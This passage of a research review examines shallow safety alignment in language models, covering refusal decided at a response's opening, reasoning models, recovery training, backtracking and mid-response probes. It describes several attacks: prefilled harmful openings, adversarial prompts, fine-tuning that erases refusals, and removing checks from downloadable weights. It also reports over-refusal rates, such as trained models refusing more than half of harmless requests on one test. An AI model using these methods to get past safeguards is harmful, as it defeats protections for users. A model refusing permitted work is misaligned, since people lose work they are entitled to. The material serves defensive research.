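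Processing 64 requests at once and checking every 15 tokens, the program generated 185 tokens per second, compared with 120.5 for the entropy-based method. But its responses were somewhat worse. GPT-4o compared them with an unaligned model's responses on 300 prompts and judged them at least as good 60.2% of the time for Llama-7B and 64.5% for Mistral-7B. The entropy-based method's rates were 64.5% and 69.8%.

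Quamar and colleagues report that each rejection discarded 15 tokens with their method and an average of 45.2 with the entropy-based one, which they cite as evidence that fixed checks catch confident errors sooner. But Li and colleagues interrupt overlong segments, for example at 32 tokens, so the comparison may have used a looser limit. The comparison also doesn't separate confident errors from others, so although the objection is sound in principle, these results don't show how often such errors occur.

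### When the guiding model is wrong too

Intervening in the right place helps only if the inserted words are better than the base model's own. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging on pairs drawn from nine newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. On 100 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% by itself, 59% with words from Gemma-3-1B, and 27% with words from Qwen3-1.7B. On some tests, the guiding model made the base model perform worse.

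Pairs with more interventions tended to do worse, and the link was statistically significant on three of the six tests. Gan and colleagues suggest that a position that is hard for the base model may also be hard for its guide. A bad word from the guide then leads to text that is even less predictable to the base model, which triggers more interventions. In their example, the guide writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the program then intervenes at 28% of the tokens, compared with 12% with a reliable guide.

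They didn't measure how often the guides were wrong at these positions, and the correlation could also arise because some pairs are poorly matched. But the number of interventions doesn't seem to cause the problem. When Gan and colleagues rejected all further guidance once it had reached 15% of the tokens, accuracy on GSM8K fell by two to nine percentage points in all four pairs they tested.

BlendIn mixes the base model's and the guide's probabilities at uncertain positions, giving more weight to the more confident model. If the base model's top probability is 0.3 and the guide's is 0.6, the guide gets a weight of about two thirds, plus a small bonus if its token is also plausible under the base model. On the full test sets, BlendIn improved on Nudging by at most two points, which is within the margin of error. A gain this small is unsurprising if the guide can be confident when it is wrong.

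### Is early position a cause or a stand-in?

Early tokens are decisive for refusals because a base model is uncertain how to begin and its possible beginnings lead to very different outcomes. Both conditions can also occur later in a response. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that base models have a larger number of plausible next tokens at the start, even after a prompt of random characters, so a gate based on position will catch many uncertain tokens whatever the task. Fu and colleagues found that the particular words in an opening accounted for more of the divergence than their position did.

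Position therefore looks mostly like a proxy, though a good one for refusals. Entropy is also a proxy, because it measures whether the model has alternatives but not whether they lead to different outcomes. Reweighting depends on how much the expected outcome varies between the candidate tokens. Computing this at every position would require running the value model at every position, and sparse steering is meant to avoid that computation.

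A fair test would separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of the model's uncertainty. It could compare four conditions, each steering five tokens per response: uncertain tokens among the first 20, confident tokens among the first 20, uncertain tokens after the first 100, and confident tokens after the first 100. All four should have the same total KL divergence from the unsteered model, since reweighting an uncertain token moves more probability than reweighting a confident one. If steering early and late uncertain tokens gave equal gains, position would add nothing to entropy as a guide to where to steer. If the early ones gave larger gains at the same entropy, position would carry information that entropy misses, perhaps because an early choice affects more of the text. Harmful requests, long factual answers and open-ended tasks would need separate results.

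A second test could use a model trained to restate every request neutrally before refusing or complying. If early position is only a stand-in for uncertainty, a controller limited to the first five tokens should lose most of its effect on this model. A controller that steers at uncertain tokens should still act where the model chooses whether to refuse, unless the model has already become confident in the wrong answer.

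## Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, enclosed in special markers, before the answer that the user sees. A response therefore has two openings, the first tokens of the reasoning and the first tokens of the visible answer, sometimes with thousands of tokens between them. The designer of a controller that acts only at the opening has to choose one of these, and the alignment of the response may not depend on either.

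### How far the reasoning settles a refusal

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests four open models on 1,946 prompts, ranging from clearly harmful to borderline. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning for each prompt, then five answers from each piece. An automatic scorer rated every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the reasoning had no effect, the scores of the five answers from one piece of reasoning would vary about as much as the scores of all 25 answers to the prompt.

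In all four models, answers varied less once the reasoning was fixed. The average standard deviation in GPT-OSS-20B was then only 0.003, though this model refused most prompts anyway. Part of the drop comes from sampling, because five answers understate the spread more than 25 do. If a model had an even chance of refusing and the reasoning made no difference, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.49 to 0.43. But for some prompts it fell from about 0.5 to almost zero, which sampling can't explain. On those prompts, the reasoning has already determined whether the model will refuse before the first token of the visible answer appears.

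To find where the outcome became fixed, the researchers took 32 such prompts for each of two models, cut the reasoning after each sentence, and let the model continue ten times from each cut. The outcome often became fixed after the first sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model, which learned to reason by imitating a larger one. It became fixed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety policies.

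For one prompt, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led the distilled Llama model to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. In a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, the same two sentences led to 0.13 and 1.00. The researchers suggest that both models inherited these associations from the teacher. If so, the first sentence works as a cue for what usually follows, much like the opening of a chat model's answer, and the later reasoning changes little. However, they chose prompts where the outcome depended on the reasoning, so the results don't show how often a first sentence decides the outcome.

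### Wrong first steps in mathematics

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that the first step of the reasoning also matters most for mathematical answers. They sampled 64 responses to each of 60 competition problems and counted the text before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach, as the first step. To judge a step, they stopped the reasoning after it, had the model answer immediately, and checked whether the answer was right.

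DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's full responses were on average 40% less accurate after a wrong first step than after a right one. Hard problems make both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong, which could produce this gap even if the first step didn't affect the answer. But the gap remained within broad groups of similar difficulty, at 33% for the easiest problems and 43% for the hardest, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

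In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues took the conclusion of a correct response, removed the sentences that stated the final answer, and used the remaining text as the first step of new reasoning. In an altered version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The distilled Qwen model solved 94.8% of the problems with the correct text and 28.5% with the altered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The effect is large, but the supplied text was almost a complete solution, so the experiment shows that a model tends to rely on a solution it appears to have written, not that it is unable to recover from a poor start.

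The team's benchmark, LaBoR, is a better test of poor starts. It pairs 53 problems with wrong first steps that a model had actually written, which average 1,355 tokens. Most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or roughly two to six problems, compared with starting from the question alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. The losses are modest, especially since Liao and colleagues kept only first steps from which two smaller models failed to recover.

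A first step in this sense is also far longer than the few tokens that carry a refusal. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the 16 most promising of 64 unfinished responses, 512 tokens of each response were enough to match the accuracy of a majority vote among all 64, but 256 tokens gave worse results.

### A safety phrase at the start of the reasoning

If the first sentence of the reasoning can decide whether a model refuses, a developer could try to choose that sentence. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two distilled models to begin their reasoning about harmful requests with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". For those requests, they trained only the eight tokens and left the rest of the reasoning to the model. Training took less than five minutes per model, compared with more than seven hours for training the same models to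 refuse outright.

The table compares this with two methods that need no training. One inserts the phrase into every response, and the other leaves the reasoning empty. StrongReject is a set of harmful requests, where a lower score is better, and MATH500 is a set of math problems.

| Method | Qwen-7B, StrongReject | Qwen-7B, MATH500 | Llama-8B, StrongReject | Llama-8B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
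| No change | 49.2 | 94.8% | 37.3 | 90.4% |
| Training to refuse outright | 26.0 | 85.0% | 20.8 | 86.6% |
| Training to write the phrase | 10.4 | 94.4% | 0.0 | 84.0% |
| Inserting the phrase | 14.8 | 94.6% | 9.8 | 80.6% |
| Empty reasoning | 0.0 | 81.2% | 0.4 | 86.2% |

For the Qwen model, the phrase removed most of the harm with almost no loss in math performance. The claim that it preserves reasoning is weaker for the Llama model, which lost 6.4 points on MATH500, though it solved only one fewer of the 30 problems on the harder AIME 2024 competition.

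When the reasoning was left empty, both models' harmfulness scores on StrongReject fell almost to zero without any training. The reasoning itself therefore seems to lead to much of these models' harmful compliance, and the phrase works by changing the course of the reasoning. The phrase was less effective when the experimenters had already started the reasoning with text that favored compliance. Training the models to write the phrase lowered the harmfulness score from 26.2 to 18.6 for the Qwen model and from 18.1 to 8.6 for the Llama model.

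Jeung and colleagues also found that, without training, placing the phrase at the start of the reasoning gave harmfulness scores 30.4 and 18.1 points lower than placing a similar phrase at the end. This seems to be only limited evidence for early intervention, because the late phrase had different wording ("Wait, lastly we need to think about safety") and came when the model had little reasoning left in which to act on it. A phrase halfway through would have been a fairer comparison.

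The Llama model also wrote the trained phrase later in its reasoning, for an average of 1.71 uses per StrongReject request and more than eight per request on one set of adversarial prompts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from these later reminders. Preventing the model from repeating the phrase would show how much the first use achieves alone.

The wording matters here, as it does in ordinary refusals. Training the Llama model to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" lowered harmfulness on another test, BeaverTails, to 2.7, compared with 7.7 for the safety phrase. But accuracy on MATH500 dropped to 47.6%, because the model also wrote the sentence on harmless problems and then stopped solving them. The safety phrase is milder and leaves the decision open, so it does less damage when the model writes it on a harmless problem.

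### Stock phrases in the training data

Developers often delete stock introductions, such as "Certainly! Here's a clear and logically structured explanation", from training data. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2026) tested whether keeping them would help. The researchers fine-tuned three distilled reasoning models on about 600 to 1,000 examples per subject, adding one of five such phrases to none, a quarter, half or all of the examples. The table shows how the results changed between adding the phrases to none of the examples and adding them to all.

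| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, StrongReject | 6.0% → 5.0% | 23.0% → 26.0% | 36.0% → 41.0% |
| Safe responses, JailbreakBench | 44.7% → 48.7% | 50.3% → 55.3% | 53.3% → 61.0% |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 55.0% → 51.7% | 87.7% → 88.0% | 65.7% → 72.3% |
| Coding, MBPP | 31.0% → 30.0% | 45.0% → 37.5% | 49.5% → 50.0% |
| Facts, TruthfulQA | 5.0% → 2.5% | 20.0% → 23.5% | 39.5% → 36.0% |

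Tomar and colleagues conclude that the phrases help with safety and mathematics but reduce factual accuracy at every model size, and that the smallest model follows them too literally. The table only partly supports this. The 7B model's score rose on TruthfulQA, although it fell on a multiple-choice version of the test. With 200 to 300 questions per test and one training run per setting, changes of a few points could also be due to chance.

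It is also unclear whether the experiment changed the opening of the response, because the formula in Tomar and colleagues' paper attaches the phrase to the question. Their explanation is that the phrases strongly influence training because the model gives them a low probability. But in the mathematics data, the average training loss on "Certainly" was 12.6, which corresponds to a probability of about three in a million. A model that still gives the word such a low probability has hardly learned to write it, so any benefit probably didn't come from the model opening its own answers that way.

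### Losing the refusal at the end of the reasoning

A good start may also not last. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, and applied it to every token of the reasoning. When poorly aligned models were given harmful requests, the probe's refusal score stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, in the fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

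Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the probe only on the last token of each sequence. Its refusal examples also came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it may have detected harmful topics. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so the probe could be detecting harmfulness throughout the reasoning rather than an intention to refuse.

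There is better evidence that something at the end of the reasoning affects the outcome. Yin and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, lowered the refusal score at this point. Switching off a few percent of the heads reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%.

The late drop seems to conflict with the finding that a first sentence can determine whether a model refuses, since both results include distilled DeepSeek models. Both can be true if the first sentence starts reasoning that will end in compliance, while the model's internal state still indicates harm until it is about to answer. The probe would then detect the outcome only late, even though it was predictable early. The two studies also used different prompts, and only one selected prompts on which the reasoning changed the outcome.

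Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on only the 700 training examples with the largest drops, from a set of about 40,000. This reduced the rate of harmful responses on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in the distilled Llama model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the distilled Qwen model. Fine-tuning on the full set reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%, respectively. Their main comparison is with larger sets chosen by other methods, not with 700 random examples. A random sample might do nearly as well, because Jeung and colleagues substantially improved safety with only eight harmful requests.

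### Many small openings

A reasoning model differs most from other models at the beginnings of sentences, and it writes many sentences between its two main openings. Li and colleagues measured how often a small model's top prediction differed from the token that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had written. The rate fell from about 0.4 at the start of a sentence to 0.15 a few tokens later, then jumped again at the next sentence. Typical mismatches were "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Mismatches between an instruction-tuned model and its base were spread fairly evenly within sentences.

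They then had the large model write at least the first 15 tokens of every sentence, and a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters took over once the two models' predictions agreed. The pair solved 66.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, as many as the large model alone, with 42% less computation. The small model alone solved 23.3%. But the large model wrote two thirds of the tokens, and when it started fewer sentences and wrote only 27%, accuracy fell to 33.3%. When the small model was an instruction-tuned one that hadn't learned to reason, the pair solved only 20.0%, even though the large model began every sentence. So good sentence openings help a model that can already reason, but they don't replace that ability.

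High uncertainty does not reliably identify the tokens that matter within the reasoning. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, found that entropy, a measure of uncertainty that some controllers use to choose where to steer, is high at both ends of a response and lower in the middle. To measure the effect of uncertain tokens, they replaced each one with the model's next most probable choice and compared the accuracy of continuations from both versions. Replacements changed accuracy considerably in the first fifth of the response but hardly at all in the last fifth, where the remaining uncertainty seems to be about how to word a result the model has already reached.

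The positions where changing a token alters the outcome need not be the ones where training helps most. When Deng and colleagues gave extra weight to later tokens in reinforcement learning, the model became more accurate than when they favored early ones. It also wrote longer responses, averaging 1,146 tokens compared with 904, so the gain may come from more reasoning rather than from the position of the reward.

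### Writing the decision down

*ShallowDefend* trains a model to state its decision at a fixed point in its output. The model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and finally its reply. This is meant to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single message looks dangerous.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on scripted conversations, rewarding only the final turn. One version of the reward checks whether the decision matches the known type of conversation, harmful or benign, and requires the model to write a reply. The other uses a separate judge model to assess the reply and also lets the model redirect the user to something safe. The table compares models trained with each version against the untrained model and the rival method with the highest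 average safety. XSB, like XSTest, measures refusals of harmless requests.

| Model and method | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, best rival | 86.3% | 52.0% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama, decision checked | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
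| Llama, reply judged | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3, untrained | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3, best rival | 85.7% | 61.5% | 20.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3, decision checked | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3, reply judged | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The gain in safety is large. For Llama, most of it comes from training, since the required format alone raised the average to at most 66.3%. For Qwen3, the format alone raised the average to as much as 71.8%, accounting for more than half of the total gain. The researchers report "somewhat higher over-refusal", which understates the increase. Refusals of harmless requests at least doubled on XSTest, and the versions trained by checking the decision refused more than half of the requests on XSB. The attacks were scripted in advance, so they couldn't adapt to the model's replies.

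The peak in KL divergence near the decision is weak evidence that the decision controls the reply. The researchers computed the divergence by scoring all models on a reply by the original model, which had no instruction to write a decision. They marked the decision's position from other responses, so the text at the peak probably contained no decision. They also switched off Qwen3's own reasoning for this test, although they had trained it with that reasoning on.

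Their interventions are more convincing. When they trained a version of Llama without the decision line, it became less safe on every test and did worse than the untrained model on the human-written attacks. Removing the assessment did much less damage. In another test, on 104 held-out attacks, they wrote the decision themselves. When they wrote REFUSE, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they wrote COMPLY, the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models remained much safer. The decision therefore strongly influences the reply, but training also made the replies themselves safer, so a wrong decision no longer determines the outcome.

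### First tokens or the point of decision

When a claim is about what settles a reasoning model's outcome, "opening" should mean the point of decision. On Young's measure, this is where the tokens so far account for, say, 95% of the variance in the outcome. On the prompts tested, that point often lies in the first sentence of the distilled Llama model's reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the remaining variance declines over many sentences, so the decision is better described as a stretch of text than as a point. Training like that in *ShallowDefend* can move much of the decision to one labelled line.

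The first tokens of the reasoning are still a practical place to intervene. They come before any decision the model makes while reasoning, so a program can insert a safety phrase there without knowing where the decision will occur. However, everything the model writes afterwards can weaken the effect. Intervening at the decision itself acts more directly, but either the program has to detect that point or the developer has to train the model to mark it, and both add work that controlling only the opening avoids.

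To test directly whether position matters, researchers could insert the same safety phrase at the start, in the middle and just before the end of the reasoning, and allow the model the same number of further reasoning tokens each time. If the phrase worked equally well anywhere before the point of decision and poorly afterwards, its distance from the first token would not matter. The first tokens would matter in themselves if the phrase became steadily less effective the later it was inserted.

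## Recovering after a bad opening, and checking the whole response

A controller that writes or forces the start of a response depends on nobody else having already written the start, and on the rest following from it. When someone has supplied a harmful opening, the controller acts too late, as the tests of SafeDecoding showed. Harm can also first appear halfway through a response that opened well. Lyu and colleagues found that even a refusal already under way can turn into a harmful answer.

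Qi and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an extreme case. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, and the model will appear safe in any test where it writes its own opening. But if someone supplies the first token, the model is certain to complete the answer. To be safe then too, a model has to be unlikely to continue a harmful answer after openings of many different lengths.

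### Training on refusals that start late

To teach this, Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the refusal in the usual way. The other half, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, choosing the length at random, and trained the model only on the refusal. Ordinary training data rarely contain such texts. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also trained it on ordinary instructions with its own original responses, which received 80% of the weight.

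The table shows how often the model continued a supplied opening into a harmful answer.

| Supplied tokens | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training had little effect on usefulness. Against a fixed reference model, Llama's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also increased Llama's divergence from the base model at the later positions of harmful answers, which ordinary alignment had left almost unchanged.

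The model also became safer in tests that supplied no opening. With one kind of adversarial prompt, the rate of harmful responses on the same set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, which is still almost one in five. With unusual sampling settings, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. These attacks probably work partly by making a bad opening more likely, so a model that can recover from one resists them better.

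All the supplied openings in the table were shorter than the longest ones used in training, so the results can't show whether the model learned to stop whenever its text is harmful or only within the first hundred tokens or so.

### The odds of turning back

Young calculates how far a penalty for failing to recover should move a model. At each position after a harmful opening, the penalty is b times the probability that the next token is not a recovery token, such as "Sorry". Training balances this against the usual KL penalty for leaving the base model. Beyond the harm horizon, the best balance multiplies the odds of a recovery token by eᵇ, which adds b to their logarithm:

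ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + b

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of a recovery token and p is the trained model's. If the base model would turn back with a probability of only 1%, and b is 5, then

ln(0.01/0.99) + 5 ≈ −4.60 + 5 = 0.40

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.40)) ≈ 0.60

The chance of turning back rises from 1% to about 60%. This shift is the same as the reweighting that Hu and colleagues apply during decoding, with a value of 1 for recovery tokens and 0 for all others. A controller could produce it without any training if it could detect that the text so far was harmful.

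Such a large shift also costs a lot of divergence from the base model:

KL = b × p − ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ × eᵇ) ≈ 3.00 − 0.91 ≈ 2.09 nats

That is nearly twice the 1.15 nats in the earlier example of a refusal's first token, and it applies at every position where the model must be able to recover. To limit the total, Young shrinks the penalty by a constant factor with each token. If b starts at 5 and shrinks by 1% per token, it is about 1.8 at the 100th token, and the chance of turning back there is 6%. By the 500th token, the chance is hardly above the original 1%. A constant penalty keeps the protection from fading, but the total divergence then grows with the length of the text, and the model may lose other abilities.

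The formula is a rough guide to the size of the effect. It weights the KL penalty equally across harmful openings, whereas the full objective weights each opening by how often the model writes it. An aligned model hardly ever writes harmful openings, so the penalty would do little to keep it close to the base model after them, and the real shift could be larger than b. However, a recovery token doesn't guarantee a recovery, since a sentence that begins with "I" can still continue harmfully.

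Young also points out that after some harmful texts, the base model has almost no chance of turning back. If p₀ is one in a million, raising it to 60% takes a penalty of about 14. Refusing midway can also be worse than finishing the response and adding context. For instance, someone following first-aid instructions may be worse off with half of them than with all of them and a warning.

### Starting again or deleting only the bad part

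A refusal in the middle of a harmful answer leaves the harmful beginning in the response. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to produce a special reset token when it has written something unsafe, and then to write a new response. The unsafe text stays in the model's input during this second attempt, where it can help the model write a safer response. The program then deletes everything up to and including the reset token before it returns the response to the user.

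The method allows only one restart per response. This keeps it compatible with standard alignment training, and the researchers observed that responses after a restart were almost always safe. But the deletion protects users only if they haven't seen the text yet. A service that shows each token as the model writes it would have to remove words already on the screen or delay showing the text.

Restarting is also wasteful when the problem is small. If a 20-token sentence goes wrong after 800 good tokens, a restart throws away all 820. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back to any point in the text and replacing only the text after it. A developer can turn this on or off for each safety policy, or change how readily it happens.

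*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and then state how many tokens to delete. To create training examples, the researchers insert a harmful passage into a complete safe answer at a place where it fits the context. They therefore know exactly how much the model should delete, and the original answer provides the correct continuation.

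Starting over makes sense when a bad opening has committed the model to a harmful answer, because everything after the opening contributes to that answer. If a long answer is acceptable except for one bad sentence, the text before that sentence is worth keeping.

### Paying less attention to the supplied text

Recovery training may not protect a model against someone who runs it on their own computer and controls how it chooses tokens. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that such users can still obtain harmful text from recovery-trained models. The paper attributes this to the training correcting the probabilities of the next tokens without sufficiently correcting their ranking.

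The remedy it proposes, PRESTO, adds a training term that discourages the model from attending to harmful supplied text. In tests on three open models, this lowered the average StrongReject score by a factor of up to 4.7.

The approach makes sense because a supplied opening influences later tokens almost entirely through attention. A model that did not attend to the opening would be in nearly the same position as one given only the request, and aligned models usually refuse in that position. But the model has to attend to the opening somewhat to detect that it is harmful. The difficulty is doing this without continuing it, and without losing the ability to continue harmless text.

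### Asking again partway through

Chat systems mark the start of the assistant's turn with a few formatting tokens, which often include the word "assistant" or "model". In alignment training, refusals usually come directly after this marker. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, insert the marker again partway through a response, so that the next token follows it directly, where the model has learned to refuse harmful requests.

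They use the marker in two ways. In the version called rethinking, the program pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the response. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program returns the refusal and ends the response. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues with the original. Rethinking needs no training, but it can add up to 20% to the number of tokens the model writes.

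The other version replaces the 20 tokens with a probe of the model's internal state at one of the marker's tokens. If the probe detects harm, the program stops the response. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the probe on about 600,000 such states, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of harmful and harmless responses. They did not change the model.

### Refusal after long openings

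Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested both versions with supplied harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate of untreated models fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after only 25 supplied tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. Rethinking raised it to over 95%, even after 500 tokens.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 supplied tokens, as a range over four sets of harmful requests. The last column shows how often each method flagged or refused harmless requests from XSTest. Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) and Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe.

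| Method | Refused or flagged after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its response was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Marker inserted, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Marker inserted, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

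Recovery training still helped at five times the longest length used in training, but it lost about half of its protective effect. So the model had learned something general about harmful text, though much of what it learned applied only near the start.

The rates for the untreated and recovery-trained models may look worse than they should. The researchers searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so a vague or harmless continuation without one counted as a failure. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, so their rates aren't directly comparable with these.

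The probe may have achieved its near-perfect result by recognizing one model's style as well as harm. The harmful responses in its training data came from a GPT model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the harmful openings in this test came from the same source. The harmless training examples came from other collections.

### A signal that grows clearer

Adversarial prompts provide a fairer test, because the model being tested writes the harmful text itself. The researchers checked each response every 25 tokens and counted an attack as successful if no check stopped it. The table shows success rates for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, averaged over four kinds of adversarial prompt.

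| Model | Untreated | Recovery training | Rethinking | Probe | Granite Guardian 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 62.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | – | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | – | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | – | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe clearly detects more than the style of a single model. *Any-Depth Alignment* claims that it brings average attack success rates below 3%. That holds for these requests, where the mean over the five models is 2.5%, but not for JailbreakBench, where the mean is 5.2%. Granite Guardian did better than the probe on four of the five models. Rethinking depends heavily on how well the original model was aligned, since it can only bring out a refusal that the model has learned to give. Most attacks on Ministral-8B still succeeded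 with rethinking.

The probe can work even when the model's own words don't, because signs of harm become clearer as the response goes on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt. As the response grew, the states at the inserted marker separated into two groups, while those at the last ordinary token became more mixed. Probes at the marker were more than 99.5% accurate across models.

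The early overlap seems to contradict Howard and colleagues, whose probes predicted refusals almost perfectly from the end of the prompt, but the two studies used different prompts. Many of the harmless examples in *Any-Depth Alignment* came from a dataset of adversarial prompts, some written to look suspicious. Chua and colleagues similarly found that a disguised request may register as harmful only while the model is answering it. Preventing harm therefore takes the least effort at the opening, but for disguised requests a controller also has the least evidence of harm at that point.

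### After further fine-tuning

Recovery training is easy to undo. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions reduced the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate after 100 supplied tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced safety less in their recovery-trained Llama model than in the original. Both results can be true because a model may still refuse at the start of a response after it has lost the ability to refuse later in one.

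The probe still caught over 99% of the supplied openings after 1,000 steps of the same fine-tuning, but it did less well with adversarial prompts. The four kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded 44%, 16%, 12% and 0% of the time against the fine-tuned Gemma model, compared with 2% each before fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a model would be wise to test the probe again, and perhaps retrain it.

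### Wrongful refusals

The table for Gemma-2-9B lists a 14% refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests for the untreated model and 0.4% for the model with the probe. For the second figure, the researchers counted only the responses that the probe flagged. Because the probe can only stop responses, the complete system would refuse at least the original 14%. The low figure shows that the probe adds few refusals. On seven ordinary tests, including mathematics and programming, it flagged at most 1.8% of the responses.

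Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that recovery-trained Gemma refused 2% or less on each of the seven ordinary tests, and slightly fewer XSTest requests than the untreated model. These results don't support their statement that recovery training often leads to wrongful refusals at double-digit rates. The statement may fit Llama-2 better, for which they also report more wrongful refusals.

### Services that no longer accept supplied openings

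A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to let users write the opening of a response. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, does not support prefills. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that, starting with the Claude 4.6 models, a request returns an error if it ends with a partial response for the model to continue. Earlier models still accept such requests, and developers can still include assistant messages elsewhere in a conversation.

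Anthropic says it made the change because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary, and it doesn't present the change as a safety measure. But the guide lists steering around unnecessary refusals among the former uses of prefills, so prefilling did affect what the models would refuse.

Anthropic now recommends that developers who want to continue an interrupted response quote the earlier text in the user's message. This has the useful side effect of placing the marker for the assistant's turn after the quoted text, much as *Any-Depth Alignment* does artificially. The model then reads the text as part of a request and starts a new response.

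In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* already excluded prefills when extended thinking was on. Since September 2026, Anthropic's service has also checked whether anything before a block of Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning has changed. For new accounts, the service returns an error by default if someone edits the earlier conversation and then sends the reasoning back. Whatever its purpose, the check makes it harder to attach a model's reasoning to a conversation that didn't produce it.

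None of these rules can protect a model with downloadable weights. The person who runs it assembles the input and can place any text after the marker, with no server to reject the request. The same person can switch off the checks in *Any-Depth Alignment*, as the paper acknowledges, or remove a separate classifier. Protection for such models has to be in the weights, as with recovery training and PRESTO, but anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune them.

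### Classifiers that read the response as it appears

On a company's own servers, a separate classifier can read the response while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes such a system for Claude 4 and later models. When a classifier detects a possible policy violation, the response ends with a code that marks it as a refusal, and the developer's program can send the request to another model. The 2025 version adds that the developer must remove or change the refused turn before continuing the conversation, or the refusals will continue. This also keeps the model from writing its next response with half of a harmful answer still in the conversation.

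How much text a classifier needs depends on how obvious the harm is. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* caught nearly all of the supplied openings at every length tested, from a few dozen tokens up. If the request is disguised, the start of the response may contain too little evidence. Waiting for more text improves the decision, but the user sees more of the response before it stops. A service can avoid this by holding back each stretch of text until the classifier approves it, which adds a short delay.

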